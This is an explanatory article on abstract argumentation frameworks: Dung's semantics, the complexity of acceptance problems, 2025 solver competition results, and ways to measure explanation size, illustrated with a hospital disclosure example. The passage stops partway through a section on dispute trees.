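# Explanation size and computational complexity in large argumentation frameworks

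## Arguments, attacks and the terms of computational complexity

An argumentation framework is a set of arguments together with a record of which arguments attack which. Researchers in artificial intelligence use frameworks to model reasoning in which a conclusion stands only until somebody raises a good enough objection, as happens in law and medicine. One proposal is to use a framework to specify what an artificial agent should value and how it should settle conflicts between values, so that people can read and dispute the reasons for its decisions. If five arguments back a decision, anyone can read them and point to the one they reject, but it is unclear whether anyone could do the same with five thousand.

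Part of the difficulty is computational, because the computer has to work out which of the five thousand arguments stand and then pick out the few that the decision depends on. For some versions of this task, no known method is fast on every input. The rest of the difficulty is for the reader, who can follow the reasons for one decision without understanding the whole body of arguments they came from.

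### Frameworks and extensions

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) gave the definitions that researchers still use. Dung aimed to make precise the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best.

Formally a framework is a pair (A, R). A is a set of arguments, which work on computation takes to be finite, and R is a set of ordered pairs of arguments. If (x, y) is in R, then x attacks y. Dung's arguments have no inside: one might be a mathematical proof and another a rumour, and the framework would look the same, because only the attacks matter. So anyone can draw a framework as dots joined by arrows. (Some later versions also attach to each argument the value it promotes, such as privacy.)

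A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. A set S defends an argument x if, for every argument that attacks x, some member of S attacks that attacker. A conflict-free set that defends all its own members is admissible. Someone who holds an admissible set of positions can answer every objection to them in the framework with an argument from the set.

Admissibility alone is a weak requirement, since the empty set always meets it. A semantics is a stricter rule that selects certain sets, called extensions, as positions a reasonable person could take. Dung defined four semantics.

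- A complete extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.
- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.
- The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension. Every framework has exactly one.

Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. A conflict-free set S is admissible exactly when S ⊆ F(S), and complete exactly when S = F(S). Applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set, produces the grounded extension. The first round yields the unattacked arguments, and each later round adds any other arguments that the current set defends, until a round adds nothing. Every round before that adds at least one argument, so a framework with n arguments reaches its grounded extension in at most n rounds.

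Every stable extension is preferred, and every preferred extension is complete. Preferred extensions always exist, though sometimes the only one is the empty set. Stable extensions need not exist. For example, if a framework has only one argument and that argument attacks itself, the only conflict-free set is the empty set, which is not stable because it attacks nothing. Dung did not think the lack of a stable extension showed a fault in the framework, which may accurately describe a problem that has no stable solution. One of Dung's examples is a matchmaking problem in which three people form a ring, each in love with the next, and no stable pairing exists among them.

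### Five arguments about a test result

Suppose a patient's daughter asks a hospital's software agent for the patient's test result. Five arguments bear on the reply:

- e: "tell the daughter the test result"
- d: "the patient asked for privacy last year"
- c: "the patient has since consented"
- b: "the patient lacks capacity, so neither request nor consent counts" (capacity being the ability to make one's own medical decisions)
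- a: "a doctor found the patient capable last week"

Argument a attacks b, b attacks c and d, c attacks d, and d attacks e. *Strong Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (Ulbricht and Wallner) uses a framework with the same shape to represent a dispute about whether to hold a conference online.

The computation of the grounded extension starts with the empty set, which defends only arguments without attackers. The only such argument is a, so the first round gives {a}. The second round adds c, because its only attacker is b and a attacks b. It does not add d, because both b and c attack d and a attacks only b. It does not add e either, because d attacks e and a does not attack d. The second round therefore gives {a, c}. The third round adds e, because its only attacker is d and c attacks d. A fourth round adds nothing, because b is attacked by a, which has no attackers, and d is attacked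 by c, which nothing in the set attacks. The grounded extension is {a, c, e}, and the agent tells the daughter.

One can also work backwards from e to find the admissible sets that contain it. Any such set must include an attacker of d, either b or c. It cannot include b, because a attacks b and nothing attacks a, so no set can defend b. It must therefore include c. Since b attacks c, the set must also include a, the only attacker of b. It cannot include d, because c attacks d. Hence {a, c, e} is the only admissible set that contains e, as Ulbricht and Wallner also find for their conference.

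The five arguments in the example form 32 possible sets, of which 12 are conflict-free and only four are admissible: the empty set, {a}, {a, c} and {a, c, e}. Only {a, c, e} is complete; {a}, for example, defends c without containing it. {a, c, e} is therefore also the only preferred extension. It is stable too, since a attacks b and c attacks d, and b and d are the only arguments outside the set.

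The semantics agree here because the hospital's five arguments contain no cycle of attacks. Dung proved that a framework with no infinite chain of attacks has exactly one complete extension, which is also grounded, preferred and stable. In a finite framework, only a cycle can produce an infinite chain.

The semantics can give different results when attacks form a cycle. Dung's paper includes the "Nixon diamond", which has two arguments: Nixon was a Republican and so not a pacifist, and Nixon was a Quaker and so a pacifist. Each attacks the other. The grounded extension is empty because both arguments are attacked, while each argument on its own forms a preferred extension.

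Something similar happens in the hospital example if a second doctor disagrees with the first. This adds a sixth argument, f, "another doctor found the patient incapable this morning", and a and f attack each other. Every argument then has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. There are two preferred extensions, {a, c, e} and {b, e, f}. In the first, the first doctor is right and the patient's consent cancels the old request for privacy, while in the second, the second doctor is right and that request never counted. The daughter gets the result in both, but for entirely different reasons.

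When a framework has several extensions, there are two usual ways to decide whether an argument is accepted. An argument is credulously accepted if at least one extension contains it, and sceptically accepted if every extension does. Under preferred semantics in the six-argument case, e is accepted in both senses, while a, b, c and f are accepted only credulously and d is not accepted in either sense. Under grounded semantics the two notions always agree because there is only one extension. Here that extension is empty, so no argument is accepted, including e.

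A cautious designer and a permissive one could thus get different behaviour from the same framework. Stable semantics adds a further problem, because if no stable extension exists, every argument vacuously belongs to all of them. Dvořák and Dunne, in *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity*, mention a common fix, which is to also require that at least one extension exist.

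### Easy problems and hard ones

A framework with five arguments has only 32 sets of arguments, so one can check them all. For 5,000 arguments, the number of sets has 1,506 digits. Checking every set is then infeasible, and solving the problem depends on whether there is a method that avoids doing so.

Dvořák and Dunne use the task of sorting 100 numbers to show that the choice of method can matter more than the speed of the computer. One method generates every possible ordering until the right one appears. There are about 10^158 orderings (their chapter says 10^200, which is too high but does not affect the point), so a machine performing a trillion steps per second could need some 10^138 years. Another method repeatedly compares neighbouring numbers and swaps any pair in the wrong order. This takes about 10,000 steps, so a machine performing only 100 steps per second would finish in under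 two minutes.

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. For frameworks, the natural measure of size is n, the number of arguments. The theory deals mostly with decision problems, which have a yes or no answer, such as "does some admissible set contain e?"

**P** is the class of decision problems that some method solves in polynomial time, meaning in at most n^k steps for an input of size n and a fixed number k. One example is checking whether a guest list is in alphabetical order. By convention, computer scientists treat problems in P as efficiently solvable, although a method that takes n^100 steps also counts as polynomial.

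**NP** is the class of problems where every yes answer has a witness, a short piece of evidence that anyone can check in polynomial time. Sudoku is the usual example, and Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) also uses it. Finding the solution can be painstaking, but checking a completed grid takes seconds. Strictly, the class concerns Sudoku grids of any size, since a 9-by-9 grid is a single finite case. For the question about e, the witness is an admissible set containing e, and checking it means going through the attacks one by one.

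**coNP**, the counterpart of NP, is the class of problems where every *no* answer has a checkable witness. Deciding whether a Sudoku has no solution is one such problem. A completed grid refutes the claim that there is no solution, but if the claim is true, there may be no short proof of it. Similarly, an admissible set containing an argument shows that the argument is acceptable, but the only apparent evidence that no such set exists is a long record of failed attempts to find one.

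**DP** contains problems that combine an NP question with a coNP question, where the answer is yes only if both answers are yes. For example, deciding whether a Sudoku has exactly one solution is in DP, because whether it has at least one solution is an NP question and whether it has at most one is a coNP question.

**The second level of the polynomial hierarchy** is defined using an oracle, an imaginary black box that answers any question from a given class in a single step. A problem belongs to the class Σ₂ᵖ if it would be in NP given an oracle for NP problems, and to Π₂ᵖ if it would be in coNP given the same oracle.

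Suppose some of the empty cells in a Sudoku grid are shaded. Can a setter fill the shaded cells with legal entries so that nobody can complete the rest? This question is in Σ₂ᵖ. The setter's entries are the witness, and checking them requires the oracle because determining that no completion exists is already hard. The matching question in Π₂ᵖ is whether a solver can always complete the grid, whatever legal entries the setter chooses. Preferred extensions lead to problems of this kind because confirming that a set is preferred requires ruling out every larger admissible set that contains it.

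A **reduction** is a fast translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. For example, one can turn a Sudoku into a list of logical conditions ("this cell holds a 4 or a 7", "these two cells do not both hold a 4") and have a program look for a way to satisfy them all. Anyone who can solve the logical problem quickly can therefore solve Sudoku quickly. Theorists more often use reductions to show that a problem is hard. If a problem already known to be hard translates into a new one, the new one is at least as hard.

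**Complete** problems are the hardest in their class. A problem is complete for NP, or NP-complete, if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP reduces to it, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for all of them. Deciding whether a road map allows a trip through every town exactly once is NP-complete. So is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by assigning true or false to each of its variables. Completeness is defined the same way for other classes, as in "coNP-complete".

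Not every problem in NP is hard, and some are later shown to be in P. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives the example of testing whether a number is prime. Mathematicians had known since the mid-1970s that this problem was in NP, and in 2002 three computer scientists in Kanpur found a method that showed it was also in P.

The exponential time hypothesis holds that 3-SAT, a standard form of satisfiability, takes exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that the hypothesis is false, with a version that a computer can check step by step. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) explains that both new algorithms are purely theoretical and do not make software faster. Whether P and NP differ was still an open question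 at the end of November 2026, according to Axios.

In November, OpenAI and Anthropic both published computer-checked proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that does not settle P ≠ NP itself. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson now feels, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off. For now, "NP-complete" means that nobody has a polynomial-time method and most specialists expect none to exist. The label no longer supports the stronger guess that the running time must grow exponentially.

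All these classes describe the worst case, meaning the hardest framework of each size, however artificial. A problem can be NP-complete even if most of the instances people encounter are easy. Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare* quotes Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, as saying that satisfiability is "solved all the time in practice".

In argumentation, too, current solvers find admissible sets containing a given argument in large frameworks, even though deciding whether such a set exists is NP-complete, as Saribatur, Wallner and Woltran note in *Explaining Non-Acceptability in Abstract Argumentation*. The difficulty depends on how the attacks are arranged as well as on the number of arguments. Dvořák and Dunne point out that in a framework without circles of attack, finding any of Dung's extensions comes down to computing the grounded one, which takes polynomial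 time. A computer would easily handle five thousand arguments arranged like the hospital's five, but a much smaller framework full of interlocking circles might be difficult.

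## How hard it is to compute extensions

Besides credulous and sceptical acceptance, people often ask whether a given set is an extension, a problem called verification. The worst-case complexity of all three problems depends heavily on the semantics.

| Semantics | Credulous acceptance | Sceptical acceptance | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | in P | in P | in P |
| Admissible sets | NP-complete | trivial | in P |
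| Complete | NP-complete | in P | in P |
| Preferred | NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Stable | NP-complete | coNP-complete | in P |

The grounded row comes from *Algorithms for Computing the Set of Acceptable Arguments* (Bengel, Thimm and colleagues, 2026), and the other rows come from *Complexity-Sensitive Decision Procedures for Abstract Argumentation* (Dvořák, Järvisalo and colleagues, 2014).

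The grounded extension can be computed in polynomial time because the round-by-round computation stops after at most n rounds. Sceptical acceptance under complete semantics also takes polynomial time, because the grounded extension is the smallest complete extension, so an argument belongs to all complete extensions exactly when it belongs to the grounded one. For admissible sets, the answer to the sceptical question is always no, since the empty set is admissible. The NP-complete entries for admissible, complete and preferred semantics are the same problem, because every admissible set is contained in a preferred extension and every preferred extension is complete.

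Preferred semantics is especially hard to compute because verifying a preferred extension requires ruling out every larger admissible set that contains it. Sceptical acceptance is harder still, since it requires an argument to be in every preferred extension. The natural evidence that an argument is not sceptically accepted is a preferred extension that omits it, but checking that the set is a preferred extension is itself coNP-complete.

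A designer might also want to know whether a framework allows only one position. Dvořák and colleagues show that deciding whether there is exactly one preferred extension is coNP-complete. *Complexity in Finitary Argumentation (Extended Version)* (Andrews and San Mauro, 2025) reports that the question is DP-complete for stable extensions, where it has the same form as asking whether a Sudoku has exactly one solution.

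### Turning a formula into a framework

The NP-complete entries rest on a translation from satisfiability. Take the formula (x or y) and (not-x or y). Each bracket is a clause, and the formula is true if every clause contains something true. Fichte, Hecher and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity of Extensions in Abstract Argumentation*, give the standard translation, which here produces seven arguments:

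- φ, for the whole formula
- c1 and c2, for the two clauses
- x, not-x, y and not-y, for the possible values of the variables

Both clause arguments attack φ, and one can read each as the objection that its clause is not yet satisfied. The arguments x and not-x attack each other, as do y and not-y. Each value also attacks any clause it makes true, so x and y attack c1, while not-x and y attack c2.

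To defend φ, a set must attack both c1 and c2. The argument y attacks both, and it also attacks its only attacker, not-y. So {φ, y} is admissible and φ is credulously accepted. In the formula, setting y to true satisfies both clauses whatever the value of x.

The framework has four preferred extensions, one for each way of assigning true or false to x and y. Two of them, {x, y, φ} and {not-x, y, φ}, contain φ. The other two are {x, not-y, c2} and {not-x, not-y, c1}, and each contains the clause that its assignment fails to satisfy.

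Adding a third clause, (not-y), introduces an argument c3, which attacks φ and has not-y as its only attacker. A set that defends φ must now include not-y, so it cannot include y. Without y, only x can attack c1 and only not-x can attack c2, so the set would need both. But x and not-x attack each other, so no admissible set contains φ. φ is therefore rejected, which matches the fact that the three-clause formula is unsatisfiable.

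A formula with v variables and m clauses becomes a framework with 2v + m + 1 arguments, so the translation is fast. Any fast method for deciding credulous acceptance would therefore also decide satisfiability quickly. In the example, the two-element set {φ, y} was enough to show that φ stands, while showing that φ is rejected required ruling out every possible defence. A hundred variables have about 10^30 assignments, and there may be no fast way to rule them all out.

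Adding one argument, not-φ, shows that sceptical acceptance under stable semantics is coNP-hard. The arguments φ and not-φ attack each other, so every stable extension contains not-φ exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, as Dvořák and colleagues explain.

### Why preferred semantics is harder

For preferred semantics, Dvořák and colleagues extend the translation differently. They divide the variables between two players, as in the Sudoku with shaded cells. A setter fixes some of the variables, and a solver then tries to make the formula true with the rest. They add one argument, s, which attacks itself and every value of the solver's variables. The only other argument that attacks s is φ. No admissible set can contain s, and an admissible set can contain any of the solver's values only if it also contains φ, which defends them by attacking s.

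Suppose the setter controls x in the two-clause formula. The solver can always satisfy the formula by making y true, and the preferred extensions are {x, y, φ} and {not-x, y, φ}. Both contain φ, so φ is sceptically accepted.

Suppose instead that the setter controls y and picks not-y. The solver then needs both x and not-x, and so loses. The corresponding preferred extension is {not-y}, which omits φ, so φ is not sceptically accepted. Neither {not-y} nor any other admissible set in this framework attacks φ. The only reason φ fails is that no larger admissible set contains {not-y}, and confirming this means checking that every larger set containing {not-y} is inadmissible. In larger frameworks, this extra check raises the problem to the second level.

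### The number of extensions

A framework can also have too many extensions to list. If 20 arguments are split into ten pairs, and each argument attacks only the other one in its pair, a preferred extension contains one argument from each pair, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 preferred extensions. Groups of three give more extensions for the same number of arguments. If each argument attacks only the other two in its group, a preferred extension contains one argument from each group, so n arguments have 3^(n/3) preferred extensions, or about 5.6 × 10^15 for 99 arguments.

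No framework with n arguments has more than 3^(n/3) preferred extensions. If two different preferred extensions had no attacks between them, their union would be a larger admissible set, which is impossible because preferred extensions are maximal. So no conflict-free set contains two preferred extensions, and there are at most as many preferred extensions as maximal conflict-free sets. John Moon and Leo Moser proved in the 1960s that a graph with n points has at most 3^(n/3) such sets.

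Acceptance can be easy to decide even when a framework has many extensions. In the ten pairs, every argument defends itself, so we can tell without listing the extensions that each argument is credulously accepted and none is sceptically accepted.

Bengel and colleagues tested how much time a program saves by not listing every extension when it needs only the full set of accepted arguments. They compared two plain methods, querying each argument separately and enumerating all extensions, with two selective ones. The selective methods search only for extensions that contain at least one argument not yet known to be accepted, and one of them also maximizes the number of such arguments in each search. On the ten pairs, that method would find ten accepted arguments in its first search and the other ten in its second, while full enumeration would go through all 1,024 stable extensions. On frameworks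 from the solver competitions of 2015 to 2023, the selective methods were significantly faster in most cases.

Counting extensions is a separate problem, and Mahmood, Hecher and colleagues summarise its known complexity in *Structure-Aware Encodings of Argumentation Properties for Clique-width* (2025). For admissible, complete and stable semantics, it amounts to counting the witnesses of an NP problem. Counting is harder for preferred semantics, because checking whether even one set is a preferred extension is a coNP problem.

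Extensions may be variations on one position or fundamentally opposed, and counting them does not distinguish these cases. Fichte and colleagues measure the distance between two extensions as the number of arguments that belong to exactly one of them. In the hospital example with two doctors, {a, c, e} and {b, e, f} are at distance 4. Deciding whether a framework has two stable extensions at least k apart is NP-complete, so in this classification it is no harder than credulous acceptance. Deciding whether the greatest distance is exactly k is DP-complete.

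They also measured these distances in 270 competition frameworks of up to 1,000 arguments, allowing 300 seconds per run. The program found a provably optimal answer for 145 of them under at least one semantics; for the rest, there was no solution or the run timed out. Among those solved under stable semantics, the median distance was 2 between the closest pair of extensions and 93 between the farthest pair. Two solvers could therefore return correct stable extensions that differ on dozens of arguments. If an agent acts on the first extension its solver finds, its recorded reasons would depend partly on the software.

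### Structures that make the problems easy

A framework without cycles always has an unattacked argument. Accepting that argument and discarding those it attacks leaves a smaller framework without cycles, so the step can be repeated until every argument is accepted or discarded.

Frameworks that are nearly free of cycles are manageable too. Suppose that deleting some k arguments would break every cycle. Each of the k is in the extension, attacked by it, or neither, which gives 3^k combinations to try. For each combination, the status of every other argument can be worked out in turn from the status of its attackers. The last step is to check that the status guessed for each of the k arguments agrees with the status of its attackers. Trying every combination finds all the complete extensions, and the preferred ones are those not contained in any other. With k = 10 there are 59,049 combinations,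 which a computer can check quickly even if the framework has thousands of arguments.

In the six-argument hospital case, k is 1 because the only cycle runs between the two doctors' findings, a and f. The status of a determines the rest, so there are only three complete extensions: {a, c, e} if a is in, {b, e, f} if the extension attacks a, and the empty grounded extension if neither holds.

The difficulty depends on the number of cycles to break, not their length. Credulous acceptance is NP-complete even in frameworks with no cycle longer than two, such as the one built from a formula. Each variable in the formula adds a separate pair of arguments that attack each other, so the number of cycles to break, k, grows with the formula.

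The parity of cycles also affects complexity. Dung proved that in a finite framework without odd-length cycles, every preferred extension is stable. An argument outside a stable extension always has an attacker inside it, so the case of {not-y} cannot arise, and sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics drops from Π₂ᵖ-complete to coNP-complete. But deleting s from the two-player construction would remove every odd cycle, and with s in place the problem is still Π₂ᵖ-complete. Dvořák and colleagues find that, for most such measures of distance, a framework only a few deletions away from one of these intermediate classes can be as hard as any other.

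Andrews and San Mauro mention two other easy classes, symmetric and bipartite frameworks. In a symmetric framework every attack is mutual, so any argument that does not attack itself can defend itself, as in the ten pairs. A bipartite framework has two camps, with attacks only between them. An algorithm can find the credulously accepted arguments in one camp by starting with the whole camp and repeatedly removing any argument with an attacker that the remaining members do not attack, until nothing changes. Members of a camp never attack each other, so the arguments that remain are admissible. A debate between two parties who never contradict themselves would be bipartite, but I would not count on a list of an agent's values being so.

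Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. A framework of low treewidth splits into small overlapping groups of arguments, and these groups form a tree. A program can work from the leaves of this tree to its root. At each step it tracks only the possible statuses of the arguments in the current group, because the groups below it connect to the rest of the framework only through the current group.

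Clique-width can be small for dense frameworks whose treewidth is large. If n arguments all attack one another, the treewidth is n − 1 but the clique-width is only 2. The clique-width of a graph is the smallest number of colours needed to build it from single coloured points. Each step puts two partial graphs side by side, changes all points of one colour to another, or draws arrows from every point of one colour to every point of another. Once two arguments share a colour, every later step affects them in the same way, so a program needs only a few facts per colour, such as whether the extension contains an argument of that colour.

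Mahmood and colleagues translate argumentation problems into logical formulas, increasing the clique-width by at most a constant factor. For clique-width k, acceptance and counting under admissible, complete and stable semantics take 2^O(k) times a polynomial in n. Sceptical acceptance and counting under preferred semantics take 2^(2^O(k)) times a polynomial in n. If we ignore the constants in the exponents, k = 5 gives a factor of 32 in the first case and about 4.3 billion in the second.

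The paper also shows that much faster methods are impossible if the exponential time hypothesis is true. The October 2026 proofs against the hypothesis, which Tamindir reported, mean that this result no longer rules out such methods.

### The 2025 solver competition

Researchers have compared solvers every two years since 2015 in the International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA). The latest edition, in 2025, had a main track for exact solvers, a heuristics track for programs that may make mistakes, a dynamic track in which the framework changes between queries, and a track for assumption-based argumentation, a related formalism that builds arguments from rules.

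*Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation*, by the organisers Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner, describes a test set of 322 frameworks, each with at least 100 arguments. Fichte and colleagues kept 270 competition frameworks after setting a ceiling of 1,000 arguments, so probably about five in six of the test set are below that size. *Efficient Incremental #SAT via Cross-Instance Knowledge Reuse* (2026) lists sizes for 14 families from the 2023 competition, many of which the organisers drew on again in 2025. Ten of these families average fewer than 1,000 arguments per framework, but frameworks in the artificial AdmBuster family have up to 200,161.

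Exact solvers had 1,200 seconds of processor time per framework, and heuristic solvers had 60. ICCMA's *Results and Data* gives an average score for each exact solver, counting a solved framework as its running time in seconds and an unsolved one as 2,400. The maximum number of unsolved frameworks can be calculated from this average. For example, an average of 88.2 over 322 frameworks means that at most 11 were unsolved. Heuristic solvers are scored by their number of correct answers.

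| Task | Best exact solver (average score) | Frameworks it solved, out of 322 | Correct answers in the heuristics track, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous, complete or preferred | mu-toksia (88.2) | at least 311 | 190 to 304 |
| Credulous, stable | Fudge (72.9) | at least 313 | 152 to 310 |
| Sceptical, stable | Fudge (103.2) | at least 309 | 167 to 307 |
| Sceptical, preferred | mu-toksia (127.2) | at least 305 | 284 to 306 |

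The best exact solvers handled at least 94% of the frameworks in each of these tasks. Sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, but in practice the leading solver left at most a handful more frameworks unsolved.

The heuristic entries varied much more. Scallop, which also competes as an exact solver, had the highest count in three of the four tasks. The lowest count for credulous acceptance under stable semantics, 152, is less than random guessing would be expected to achieve. These counts are only a rough guide to accuracy, because they do not separate wrong answers from missing ones and the organisers could not establish the right answer in 66 cases. Heuristic solvers do not have to supply evidence, whereas a solver in the main track that answers yes to a credulous question must return a set that proves it.

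The dynamic track more closely resembles the use of a value specification that people keep revising. Only two solvers entered, and Scallop had the better average score in three of the four tasks, with averages between 239 and 355. In the fourth, sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics, the solvers disagreed on one instance, and Scallop's score is 229.6 on the organisers' slides but 2,348.9 in the published results. In *ICCMA 2025*, Wallner (2026) says only that the final results are "slightly updated", so it is unclear how to interpret the published score.

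### How solvers get through large frameworks

The leading solvers mostly rely on SAT solvers, general programs for satisfiability. This requires translating in the opposite direction, from framework to formula. In Bengel and colleagues' version, each argument gets three variables, for "in", "out" and "undecided", and exactly one of them must be true. An argument is in exactly when all its attackers are out, and out exactly when at least one attacker is in. Every assignment that meets these conditions describes a complete extension. To check whether some complete extension contains e, one adds the condition that e is in.

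A SAT solver first draws whatever conclusions it can without guessing. In the five-argument hospital case, this settles every argument, by the same steps as computing the grounded extension. Size is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, because a solver can settle the grounded part of a huge framework before it starts guessing.

When the solver can draw no more conclusions, it guesses. Take the seven-argument framework for (x or y) and (not-x or y), with the condition that φ is in. Both clause arguments, c1 and c2, must then be out. Suppose the solver guesses that not-y is in. Then y is out, so x must be in to attack c1 and not-x must be in to attack c2, which is a contradiction. The solver drops the guess and records a new condition, that φ and not-y are never in together. This technique is called conflict-driven clause learning. It saves little work here, but in a formula with hundreds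 of variables, a single recorded conflict can rule out a huge number of combinations.

For sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics, one formula of manageable size is generally not enough, so Dvořák and colleagues call the SAT solver repeatedly. In outline, the program finds an admissible set without the argument and keeps searching for a larger one. If the set cannot be enlarged further and still lacks the argument, the argument is not sceptically accepted. Otherwise the program adds a condition that excludes what it has already covered and searches again. The number of calls can be exponential in the worst case but stays small for frameworks with, for example, few preferred extensions that are not stable.

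Differences between argumentation solvers may be mainly due to which SAT solver they use. The 2025 competition therefore added a comparison in which every entrant used the same SAT solver, CaDiCaL, according to the preliminary report in the workshop proceedings edited by Cocarascu, Doutre and colleagues (2025).

### What the benchmarks leave untested

The success rates depend on which frameworks the organisers chose. Many come from generators that produce random graphs or deliberately difficult structures, and others are translations of planning problems, traffic networks and databases. One of the two new generators in 2025 is designed to produce frameworks in which sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics is hard to decide, and the other takes samples from existing frameworks. In its call for benchmarks, ICCMA said that instances that challenge current solvers "may be of particular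 interest". This collection is useful for comparing solvers, but it is not a sample of the frameworks people would write to describe an agent's values.

Extensions could well be easier to compute for such a specification. Its writers might organise it by topic, with few cycles between topics, and an ordering of values would turn some mutual attacks into one-way attacks. The assumption-based track offers slight evidence for this. One set of its benchmarks came from a generator inspired by a real application, and Apostolakis and colleagues describe it as computationally simple for the competition's tasks. But that is one application in a different formalism, and a specification that records many unresolved moral disagreements could just as easily contain many interlocking cycles.

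The queries are artificial too. The organisers picked the argument to ask about at random, excluding arguments that attack themselves or have no attackers. Someone affected by a decision would ask about the argument behind it, which may be much easier or much harder to settle than a random one.

The competition also gives no extra credit for smaller answers, so a solver that returns an admissible set of 4,000 arguments scores the same as one that returns a set of four. Finding the smallest such set is a separate optimisation problem that the competition does not include.

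## What counts as an explanation and how its size is measured

Before a program can look for the shortest explanation, someone has to decide what counts as an explanation and which of its parts to count toward its size. Researchers have proposed several kinds of explanation. If the patient's son asks why the hospital's agent told his sister the test result, these range from a single argument to a list of five, and one kind becomes infinitely long once the second doctor disagrees with the first.

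### From the whole extension to sufficient sets

The simplest explanation is the whole extension, so the agent accepted e because e belongs to {a, c, e}. This works when the framework has only five arguments, all bearing on one question. But a real hospital's framework would also cover medication and visiting hours, and its grounded extension would include every accepted argument on those subjects. Borg and Bex (2024), in *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation*, object that an extension can contain arguments with no influence on the one being explained.

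They illustrate the problem with a simplified version of a system that the Dutch police use to assess complaints about online trade fraud. Its arguments cover every possible answer to the questions for the complainant. There are only 20 of them, but they produce 35 preferred extensions, ten of which contain an argument that the case is fraud. A complainant who received all ten would still have to work out what mattered.

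Any admissible set containing e is also an explanation, and it can leave out arguments on other subjects. In the hospital example, this doesn't make the explanation smaller, because {a, c, e} is both the extension and the only admissible set containing e. But if the framework had another 4,995 arguments and none of them attacked a, c or e, {a, c, e} would still be admissible, while the grounded extension might have thousands of members.

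Borg and Bex define two further kinds of explanation, both limited to relevant arguments. An argument is relevant to e if it does not attack itself and a chain of attacks leads from it to e.

- A set is **sufficient** for e if its members are relevant to e, do not attack one another, and defend both themselves and e.
- An argument is **necessary** for e if it is relevant to e and every admissible set containing e also contains it.

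For e, the only sufficient set is {a, c}, and a and c are both necessary. The size of the explanation depends on whether it includes the explained argument. *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (Borg and Bex, 2020), where the definitions first appeared, leaves it out, so the explanation for e is {a, c} and the explanation for an argument without attackers, such as a, is the empty set. The 2024 version includes it, so the explanation for e is {a, c, e}.

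When the second doctor's finding, f, joins the framework, {a, c} and {b, f} are each sufficient for e, but no argument other than e itself is necessary. *Beyond But-for Test* (Liu, Shao and Liao, 2026) discusses the simplest case of this kind, in which two arguments both attack the only attacker of a third. Removing just one of the two changes nothing, because the other still defends the third argument. A list of necessary arguments would therefore be empty, even though the third argument would not be accepted without at least one of the two.

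Explaining sceptical acceptance requires more information, because e has to belong to every extension. Borg and Bex list the defenders of e in each extension, so with two doctors the explanation consists of both {a, c} and {b, f}. Such lists can grow exponentially. Suppose e had ten attackers, each attacked by both members of a different one of the ten pairs described earlier. All 1,024 preferred extensions would then contain e, each with a different set of ten defenders. A person could explain this in one sentence by saying that e's attackers are all defeated, whichever argument in each pair is accepted.

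Liu and colleagues also compare sufficient sets with root reasons, an earlier proposal by Liao and van der Torre. A root reason traces the defence of an argument back to arguments that have no attackers or that defend themselves. With one doctor, the root reason for e is just {a}, the argument that a doctor found the patient capable last week.

### Including the defeated arguments

The set {a, c, e} does not include the patient's old request for privacy. If the son remembers that request, he has to check the framework for its status. A labelling avoids this by marking every argument as in, out or undecided, as SAT-based solvers do. Every attacker of an accepted argument has to be out, so the labelling also lists the defeated arguments.

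The labelling for e has a, c and e in, and b and d out. *Strong Admissibility, a Tractable Algorithmic Approach (proofs)* (2022) defines the size of a labelling as the number of arguments that are in or out. By that measure the explanation has size five, although the set it is based on has three arguments.

The labelling of a minimal admissible set with k members has at least 2k − 1 elements, nearly twice as many as the set. Every member except the explained argument must attack some attacker that no other member attacks, since otherwise it could be dropped. The set therefore has at least k − 1 attackers, and the labelling includes these as well as the k members. The labelling has no maximum size for a given k, because one argument can attack any number of attackers.

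The choice of measure can change which explanation is shorter. With two doctors, {a, c, e} and {b, e, f} have three members each. But a labelling based on {a, c, e} must also label b, d and f out, for a total of six elements, while one based on {b, e, f} must label only a and d out, for a total of five.

The ranking can also reverse. Suppose the patient had signed a general waiver, w, which attacks d, and that w and each of a hundred legal objections attack each other. The set {w, e} has two members, fewer than {a, c, e}, but its labelling has 103 elements because d and all hundred objections are out.

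### Dispute trees

A dispute tree presents the defence as an exchange between a proponent and an opponent. In Fan and Toni's *On Explanations for Non-Acceptable Arguments*, the proponent starts with the argument to explain. Each of the proponent's arguments has one opponent node below it for every argument that attacks it. Each opponent node has at most one reply below it, which must attack the opponent's argument. The tree is admissible if every opponent node has a reply and no argument appears on both sides. The proponent's arguments then form an admissible set.

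The admissible tree for e is a single line. The proponent puts forward e, the opponent replies with d, the proponent with c, the opponent with b, and the proponent ends the exchange with a.

With two doctors the tree never ends, because the opponent answers a with f and the proponent can only answer f with a again. Fan and Toni's definition allows infinite trees, so this one still counts as admissible, though its proponent uses only three different arguments.

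Trees can also become huge when the framework has no cycles. In one example, an argument x0 has two attackers, and x1 attacks both of them. Two more arguments attack x1, and x2 attacks both of those. The pattern continues for ten levels, up to x10, which has no attackers. This framework has 31 arguments, the 11 from x0 to x10 and the 20 between them.

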